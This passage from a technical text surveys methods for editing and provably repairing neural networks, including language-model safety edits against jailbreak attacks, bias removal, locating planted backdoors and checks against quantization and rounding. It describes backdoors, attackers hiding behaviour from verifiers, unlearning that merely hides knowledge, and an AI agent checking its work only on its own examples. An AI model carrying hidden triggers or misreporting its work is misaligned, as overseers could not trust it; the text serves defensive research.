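DINM, a 2024 method designed for this purpose, compares the model's internal values for unsafe and safe inputs to choose where to edit, then adjusts the weights there to suppress the unsafe answer. FT-M skips the comparison and fine-tunes the model on attacks paired with safe answers. Dong and colleagues tested both methods on six open models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, using attacks that each combined a harmful question with text meant to make the model answer it.

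In a test with 50 attacks, DINM removed nearly all the unsafe answers. But after the edit, Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing but repetition, such as the same word over and over. Only Qwen2-7B still gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Safety classifiers usually label repetitive output as safe, since it contains nothing harmful.

Dong and colleagues varied the strength of the edit, using five learning rates and between one and 15 editing steps, but this did not solve the problem. The weakest edits did little to reduce unsafe answers. Stronger edits generally left fewer unsafe answers but caused more repetition, much as a classifier can become fair by rejecting everyone.

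They then counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures, chose the best settings for each model, and used DINM to edit against ten attacks one after another. After each edit they tested all ten:

| Model | Result as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Failures fell at first, but rose after more than eight edits |
| Ministral-8B | Edits interfered with each other, and unsafe answers increased |
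| Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B | Severe repetition |

The experiment used only one random order of the attacks, so another order might have worked better. Still, ten attacks are very few for a chatbot that anyone can use. Edits made in English also did little against the same attacks in eight other languages, except when DINM was used to edit Qwen2-7B.

These measurements don't cover harmless requests, because every test input was an attack. A model that refused every request would have had no failures. A test of refusals would need harmless requests too, preferably ones that closely resemble the harmful requests.

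A method by Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, uses such pairs of requests to decide which weights to change. One request asks how to carry out a phishing attack and its partner asks how to protect against one. CNT copies weights from a donor model that already behaves as desired into a recipient with the same architecture:

θ′ = θ(recipient) outside the selected weights, and θ(donor) on the selected weights.

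To choose a donor, CNT replaces a random 10% of the recipient's weights with the donor's and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It repeats this several times for each candidate and prefers the donor that causes the smallest change. It then uses the paired requests to estimate how much each weight difference contributes to the models' difference in behaviour, and copies the donor's weights with the largest estimated contributions.

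Zhao and colleagues tested CNT on seven models with 3.2 to 15.7 billion weights. It typically changed 0.012% to 0.24% of the weights, or about 1 million to 19 million in a model with 8 billion. When CNT added a missing function, average accuracy at that function rose by 40.84%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose by 0.26 points. They also used CNT to remove bias. Most models lost less than 1% of their general performance, but a multiple-choice exam is a poor test of whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests.

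CNT needs a donor model with the same architecture that already has the desired behaviour. It doesn't have to construct that behaviour, which may be why it does less damage than DINM, although the two studies used different tests. If safety behaviour depends on a small share of the weights, small changes can also damage it, so the model needs a new safety test after any later edit or fine-tuning.

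### Reducing stereotyped output

Stereotypes are easier to specify, at least for single sentences. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares a stereotyped sentence, "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", with one that replaces "soft" with "determined". An unbiased model should assign both the same probability. A third version uses "fish" instead, which makes the sentence meaningless, to check that the model can still distinguish sensible language from nonsense.

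BiasEdit trains small editor networks that produce the weight changes. For each edited layer, the editor receives the gradient of the bias measure with respect to the layer's weights and returns a change that the program adds to them. During training, the editors minimize

KL(Pₛ ‖ Pₐ) + KL(Pₐ ‖ Pₛ) + λ · KL(P before ‖ P after).

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. Pₛ and Pₐ are the edited model's probabilities for the stereotyped and the opposite sentence. The last term compares the probabilities of the meaningless sentence before and after the edit, and λ sets the term's importance. Training the gender editors for Mistral-7B took about five hours on one graphics processor.

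The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so the ideal is 50%. The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. The last column gives the points lost on it after the edits for gender, race and religion:

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Language score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
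| GPT2-medium | 65.6% to 49.4% | 61.6% to 56.3% | 62.6% to 53.6% | 8.8, 5.1, 1.9 |
| Gemma-2b | 69.3% to 48.6% | 64.2% to 55.9% | 62.4% to 47.4% | 4.8, 4.4, 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2% to 46.2% | 65.0% to 51.5% | 56.1% to 50.4% | 8.8, 8.6, 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 72.3% to 49.2% | 65.0% to 53.5% | 60.9% to 51.1% | 13.4, 11.8, 10.0 |

BiasEdit almost always came closer to 50% than the four older methods in the comparison. In the last column, Llama3-8B lost at least ten points in all three categories, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' description of the effect on language ability as small or absent. The losses were smaller on general tests. Llama3-8B dropped from 70.0% to 65.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a text, but no other result fell by more than two points.

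A stereotype score of 50% can also mean that the model is broken, because a model that chooses at random scores 50%. When Xu and colleagues left out the last term of the formula, the gender score of GPT2-medium was 52.6%, close to ideal, but its language score fell from 93.4% to about 41%, worse than guessing. Even a working model could score 50% by strongly preferring the stereotype in half the pairs and its opposite in the other half. A score of 50% is therefore a weaker condition than equal probabilities in each pair.

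The results are also weaker evidence of generalization than the size of the test suggests, because the editors compute their changes from batches of the test sentences. The scores therefore seem to describe sentences that each edit was meant to correct. In a better test, which replaced the key words with synonyms, the edit brought eight of 12 scores closer to 50%, left one unchanged and moved three further away. One of those three was Mistral-7B's gender score, which went from 48.2% to 58.2%. Three of the eight improvements were for Llama3-8B, but its scores after the edit match those in the main test to within 0.01 points, possibly because of a copying error.

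Editing the last blocks did less damage to language ability than editing the first ones, as with image classifiers. Xu and colleagues tested only prepared sentences, and say that longer answers and text continuation still need testing.

### Locating a backdoor

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, planted backdoors in open models by fine-tuning, then compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison pointed to the neurons behind the planted behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that find such behaviour from the weights.

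Like SHARPEN's ranking, this comparison requires a clean version of the network. This requirement is more realistic for language models, because many companies fine-tune a public model and anyone can download the original. But the comparison cannot find a backdoor that was already in the original.

Once the neurons are found, one could restore their original weights, much as CNT copies weights from a donor, but this might also undo useful fine-tuning, and the backdoor might use other neurons as well. Research on unlearning, a related task that tries to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, also gives reason for caution. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Min and colleagues' image classifiers had the same weakness, and their backdoors returned after a little further training. If a repaired model no longer reacts to its trigger,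 testers should therefore also check whether brief retraining restores the reaction.

### Does a neuron have one job?

For years, the usual view was that if a neuron has several unrelated functions, changing it to correct a fault will disturb the others. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, editing patterns across many neurons would be safer than editing single ones.

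Cammarata disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. The essay reports preliminary checks of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. A pole is either the positive or the negative values of a neuron. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

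According to the essay, many apparent mixtures are jobs that developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as a single job.

For repair, the percentage is too optimistic in one respect, because a neuron's positive and negative poles use the same column of W. If the two poles serve different functions, an edit to that column can disturb both.

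Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output, as well as what makes it active. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron with a single output can still have two unrelated uses. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening it to stop the model naming the program could also make the model worse at naming the evangelist, and a test on questions about passwords would not detect this.

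They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. So a repair that changes only a few neurons may fail even if every neuron is easy to understand. ROME avoids this problem because its rank-one change can alter the columns of all the neurons in a layer.

How often the model relies on each neuron also matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features extracted with separately trained networks do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also describe neurons as sparse and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In the model they tested, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the active parts raised the prediction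 error by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. If 21.5% of the neurons are necessary for each token, the average neuron is necessary for 21.5% of tokens. Some neurons are surely much more specialized, but a typical one contributes to a great deal of text that has nothing to do with the fault.

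Switching off even a perfectly specialized neuron might be a mistake. A neuron that only recognizes phishing would be active for both requests in CNT's example, the attacker's and the one from someone who wants protection, so switching it off could make the model worse at both. If Cammarata is right, an editor can predict this from a description of the neuron, which would be an advantage over ranking neurons by a score. The editor would still need to test the edited model on harmless requests.

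### How far proof reaches

*WARP* guarantees that two language classifiers label a list of sentences correctly. In 2024, Tao and Thakur's *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* extended proof to whole regions of inputs. Their program, PREPARED, puts limits on the output directly into a linear program with the new weights as unknowns, without using the corners of the region or a separate search for counterexamples.

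Take a neuron that multiplies an input x between 1 and 3 by an unknown weight w. For any given w, the product is largest at one end of the range, so an upper limit p only has to satisfy

p ≥ w and p ≥ 3w.

Both conditions are linear in w. If a ReLU follows, its upper limit q must satisfy q ≥ p and q ≥ 0. Its lower limit is the neuron's lower limit multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. In the next layer, the limits on the inputs are unknown, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear. PREPARED therefore keeps the weights of later layers fixed and changes only their constant terms. It can also leave the early layers unchanged, which keeps the linear program small enough for large networks.

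Like interval bounds, these limits ignore how neurons depend on each other. For example, the network ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) outputs x when x is between 1 and 3. Lowering the first weight from 2 to 1.67 would be enough to keep the output at most 2. But separate limits allow the first neuron to take its value at x = 3 while the second takes its value at x = 1. The smallest l1 change that meets the requirement under these limits lowers the first weight to 1, which is three times the necessary change and makes the network output zero for every input. For the same reason, the linear program can have no solution even when a repair exists.

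On benchmarks from the 2022 competition for neural network verifiers, PREPARED did well despite this. Tao and Thakur compared it with two methods that they built by combining earlier editing techniques with a verifier, one based on APRNN and the other on DL2, which adds the property to the training objective:

| Task | PREPARED | With DL2 | With APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce one property, 423 problems | 423 | 185 | 117 |
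| Enforce all of a network's properties, 66 problems | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED solved each of the 423 single-property problems within 45 seconds. The other methods had ten minutes for each.

Tao and Thakur also used PREPARED on BERT models that classify the sentiment of a text. The property was local robustness, meaning that the label must stay the same throughout a small region around an input. For text, as with *WARP*'s radii, this region is a set of numerical values inside the model, so the proof does not necessarily cover a given rewording of the sentence.

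*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents a second method, ProGrad, and applies it to newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. ProGrad constrains how strongly each part of an input influences the output. One measure of this influence is the difference between the input and a neutral baseline, multiplied by the average gradient along the line between them. Like APRNN, ProGrad fixes whether each ReLU neuron is on or off for the listed inputs. This makes the gradient linear in the weights that may change, so a linear program can find the edit.

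In one example, a small Llama 3 model classified a positive sentence as negative. Tao and Thakur used a larger model, which classified it correctly, as the reference for how much each word should influence the answer. After the edit, the small model's word influences were close to the reference and its answer was correct. The guarantee covers the influences for the listed sentences, and current versions of ProGrad do not extend it to regions. It also depends on the larger model relying on the right words.

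Similar methods could provide a limited guarantee about a chatbot's answers. For a fixed request, the scores for the first token of the answer are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program could find weights that make "Sorry" the most likely first token for each of 100 harmful requests. Each request would add one inequality for every other token in the vocabulary. The guarantee would not cover the rest of the answer or other wordings of the same requests.

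## Checking a repaired network before use

A repaired network usually comes as a file of weights with a short claim, such as "provably repaired with a minimal change". Checking starts with the claim, because the claim determines which other checks are necessary.

### Read the claim

The first check is which inputs the proof covers. They may be a list of individual inputs, a few slices of the input space, or a whole box, which sets a range for each input value. What a box covers depends on the units. Suppose a network receives ages divided by 100, and the proof covers values from 0.2 to 0.6, or ages 20 to 60. If the finished product divides ages by 80 instead, the same box covers ages 16 to 48, and the proof no longer applies to a 55-year-old.

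A repair is "minimal" only for a particular layer and norm, so the claim should name both. The proof must also cover the network that will run. Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof, for example, applies only to their two-channel network. If an engineer copies the new weights into an ordinary network because the company's software supports nothing else, the listed inputs can fail again. Running every listed input through the finished product would reveal this.

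There is no such quick test for a region of inputs, and most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the theoretical network and the one that runs on a device are different mathematical objects. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. They also show that an attacker can exploit these differences to hide behaviour from a verifier.

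Rounding errors can make a robustness proof false, and how much this matters depends on where the network came from. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for test images whose label a program had proved stable but changed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic when the image was slightly altered. Murray found none in three normally trained classifiers at the usual distances, because the rounding errors were tiny and most proofs had wide margins. Murray then added to one network large constants that almost cancel in exact arithmetic. Its accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 proofs became false. A network from an untrusted source therefore needs a proof that accounts for the arithmetic of the device it runs on.

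### Test on three separate sets

The network then needs testing on the repair set, on similar faulty inputs not used in the repair, and on ordinary inputs. An error on the repair set means that the claim is false or someone installed the wrong file. Tests on the similar faulty inputs measure generalization, and tests on the ordinary inputs measure drawdown.

Inputs used to choose the layer, the settings or the best of several attempts can't be in the second or third set, because they influenced the repair. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani describe a typical mistake. GPT-6 Astra had to compress a layer of an image network using 64 example images, and it checked the result only on those 64. In one version of the task, only one of eight attempts passed on unseen images.

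Inspecting a repaired network's weights is no substitute for running it on real data. In one task, a model had to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy, without any photographs to test them on. When the proposals were three to six points from the required accuracy, only 2 of 27 attempts passed.

Accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change, so the tests should count corrected and broken inputs separately, as Sohn and colleagues do with their repair rate and break rate. *NeuRecover* (2022) reports many such changes after retraining, sometimes within a single class, and anyone who had checked the risks of the old failures then has to repeat that work. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* therefore distinguishes a supplier's promise that overall accuracy will not fall from a promise that no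 correctly classified input of the repaired class will become misclassified.

### Break the results down by class and group

An average can hide a large loss in a small group. Here is an invented example in which the group makes up 5% of the test cases:

| | Cases | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 500 | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 8,550 (90%) | 8,550 (90%) |
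| Total | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 8,900 (89%) |

Suppose a repair lowers accuracy by 20 points for a group that makes up 5% of a 10,000-case test set. Average accuracy falls by only 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. If the repair also corrected 100 cases outside the group, the average would not change.

In a network that classifies 100 kinds of object, Song and colleagues found that a backdoor repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst class fell by between 24 and 26 points. They recommend reporting the loss in the worst class together with the average loss in the worst 20% of classes. Suppose a network has 20 classes, and the four largest losses are 30, 0, 0 and 0 points after one repair and 30, 28, 26 and 24 after another. The worst class loses 30 points in both cases, but the average loss over the worst four classes is 7.5 points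 after the first repair and 27 after the second.

Small classes also produce false alarms. Suppose a repair changes whether the network is right on 15 inputs in a class, and 12 of the changes are for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 or more would be for the worse only 1.8% of the time. With 20 such classes, however, the chance that at least one looks this bad is 30%. Testing a fresh sample from the suspicious class can show whether the repair really harmed it.

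After a fairness repair, the breakdown should also include the number of favourable decisions in each group.

### Put a limit on the failure rate

Suppose a safety rule holds on all 10,000 sampled inputs. If the true violation rate is p and the samples are independent, each one satisfies the rule with probability 1 − p, so the probability of seeing no violations in n samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

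p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For n = 10,000 the limit is 0.03%. A single violation raises it by more than half:

| Samples | Limit with no violations | Limit with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% |

A group that makes up 5% of 10,000 samples has only 500 of its own, so its limit is 0.6%.

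The samples must be independent of each other and of the repair. If the 10,000 pictures are frames from ten videos, and all frames of a video succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten samples and the limit is 26%. If the repair method kept adjusting the weights until these samples showed no violations, the formula does not apply.

Even a valid limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. Suppose a network breaks a rule in one of every million encounters drawn at random from the rule's input box. A sample of 10,000 would miss the fault 99% of the time, but an aircraft that flies the same approach every day might meet that encounter daily. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so checking the network requires a directed search as well as sampling.

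Testing a repaired network on a very large sample can still reveal rare damage. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model's edits removed all 16 flaws detected in networks that make clinical decisions. In a search of about 20 million further requests per repair, 12 repairs broke no correct decisions and two broke one each.

### Verify again after rounding

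Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which makes a network smaller and faster. It can also undo a repair, especially one that changes the weights as little as possible, because a linear program tends to find a solution that only just satisfies the property.

The example that Sotoudeh and Thakur use for point repair shows this. After the repair, the two changed weights are w₂ = 1.6 and w₃ = 2.133, and the outputs are

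N′(0.5) = −0.5w₂ and N′(1.5) = −1.5w₂ + 1.5w₃ − 1.

Suppose the device stores weights in steps of 1/32. The weights become 1.594 and 2.125, and both outputs leave their permitted ranges:

| | Permitted range | Smallest repair | After rounding | Repair with margin | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at 0.5 | −1 to −0.8 | −0.800 | −0.797 | −0.808 | −0.813 |
| Output at 1.5 | −0.2 to 0 | −0.200 | −0.203 | −0.153 | −0.156 |
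| Total weight change | | 1.733 | | 1.796 | |

A safety margin keeps rounding from pushing the outputs out of their ranges. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, or 1/64, which shifts the output by at most 1/64 times the number the weight multiplies. The largest possible shift is therefore 0.5/64 = 0.008 for the first output and (1.5 + 1.5)/64 = 0.047 for the second. Requiring the outputs to stay that far inside their ranges makes the total change 3.6% larger, and the rounded network then passes. But with steps of 1/4, the second output would need a margin of 0.375 on each side of a range only 0.2 wide, so the linear program would have no solution.

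Rounding can also erase a repair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual formula for N bits:

rounded weight = s · round(w/s), with the step s = (largest absolute weight)/2^(N−1).

Rounding a repaired network's weights to fewer bits can erase small edits. If the largest weight is 1, the step between rounded values is 0.0078 with 8 bits and 0.125 with 4 bits. An edit that raises a weight from 0.30 to 0.31 survives 8-bit rounding, which gives 0.297 before the edit and 0.313 after it. With 4 bits, both values round to 0.25, so the edit is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) points out that this is likely whenever a change is smaller than half a step.

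Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on language models that had undergone unlearning. With unlearning methods that also aim to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed, but 83% after 4-bit rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that 8-bit steps are often fine enough to keep such small changes, while 4-bit steps mask them. Concentrating the change in a few layers helps only partly. With the method in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), a score for remaining memorized text rose from 1.24 to 2.44 on a ten-point scale after 4-bit rounding, compared with a rise from 2.06 to 3.68 for a common alternative. A simple check is to round both the original and the repaired network and count how many of the edited weights still differ.

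Rounding the weights changes the mathematical problem, so Wurm advises that a repair tool should state whether it solves the problem for continuous or rounded weights. The recipient can ask whether the proof was done before or after rounding. Wurm also proves that checking a property for every set of weights within a small tolerance is, as far as anyone knows, a harder kind of problem than checking one fixed set, and that tightening the tolerance does not make it easier. It is therefore better to round first and verify the result than to try to prove that every possible rounding would be safe.

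*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) found that some properties of small classifiers held only with very few bits, while others tended to hold as the number of bits grew. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, treat the safety of a quantized network as a separate question from its relation to the original. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, built a complete verifier for quantized networks and tested it on image networks that they had quantized with the common software library PyTorch.

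### Recheck earlier repairs and other properties

Fu and Li warn that a repair for a new input can undo an earlier one. Suppose a network computes the score ax₁ + bx₂, and both weights are zero. The first repair must raise the score at (2, 1) to at least 2, and the smallest change sets a to 1. This also raises the score at (1, 0) from 0 to 1, but that score must not exceed 0. If someone notices this error only later, the smallest change that corrects it sets a back to 0, which undoes the first repair.

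Solving both requirements together gives a = 0 and b = 2, a change twice as large as either separate repair. Each new repair should therefore include all earlier requirements, and the recipient should retest the network on the old repair sets and check every other property it must satisfy. An ACAS Xu network that now satisfies one rule may have started to break another, and a network repaired for gender fairness may have become less fair by age.

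In *WARP*, larger repair sets improved accuracy on other misleading sentences by up to 36% but reduced general accuracy by 5% to 10%.

A proof applies only to one exact set of weights, so any later training invalidates it. Min and colleagues found that even a little further training can bring a backdoor back. Storing a checksum of the weight file with the proof lets users check whether the installed network is the verified one.

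### Symptoms and likely causes

A fault may still be repairable when a linear program has no solution, sometimes because the limits on the change are too strict. In one *WARP* task, BERT could be repaired with a rank-two change but not a rank-one change. Of the five approaches that Fu and Li compare, only their own guarantees a patch for every faulty input.

If a verifier answers "unknown", the property remains unproved until another method settles it.

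| Symptom | Likely causes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the repair set but poor on similar inputs | Too few or too uniform examples; a change that fits the examples without touching the fault; an unsuitable layer | Add more varied examples, or repair an earlier layer |
| Fairer, but accuracy is close to the share of the most common answer | The network gives almost everyone the same answer | Count favourable decisions in each group, and add a requirement that rules out a constant answer |
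| Overall accuracy steady, but one class much worse | The edited neurons also served that class | Add inputs from that class to the list of predictions that must stay the same |
| Linear program has no solution | Contradictory requirements; too large a margin; neuron states fixed in advance; too few weights free to change | Remove requirements one at a time to find the conflict, then try another layer or method |
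| Verifier undecided | Bounds too loose; region too large; not enough time | Search for a counterexample, split the region, or use a complete verifier |
| Fault returns after compression | Weight changes smaller than half a rounding step; no safety margin | Repair again with a margin, round, and verify the rounded network |
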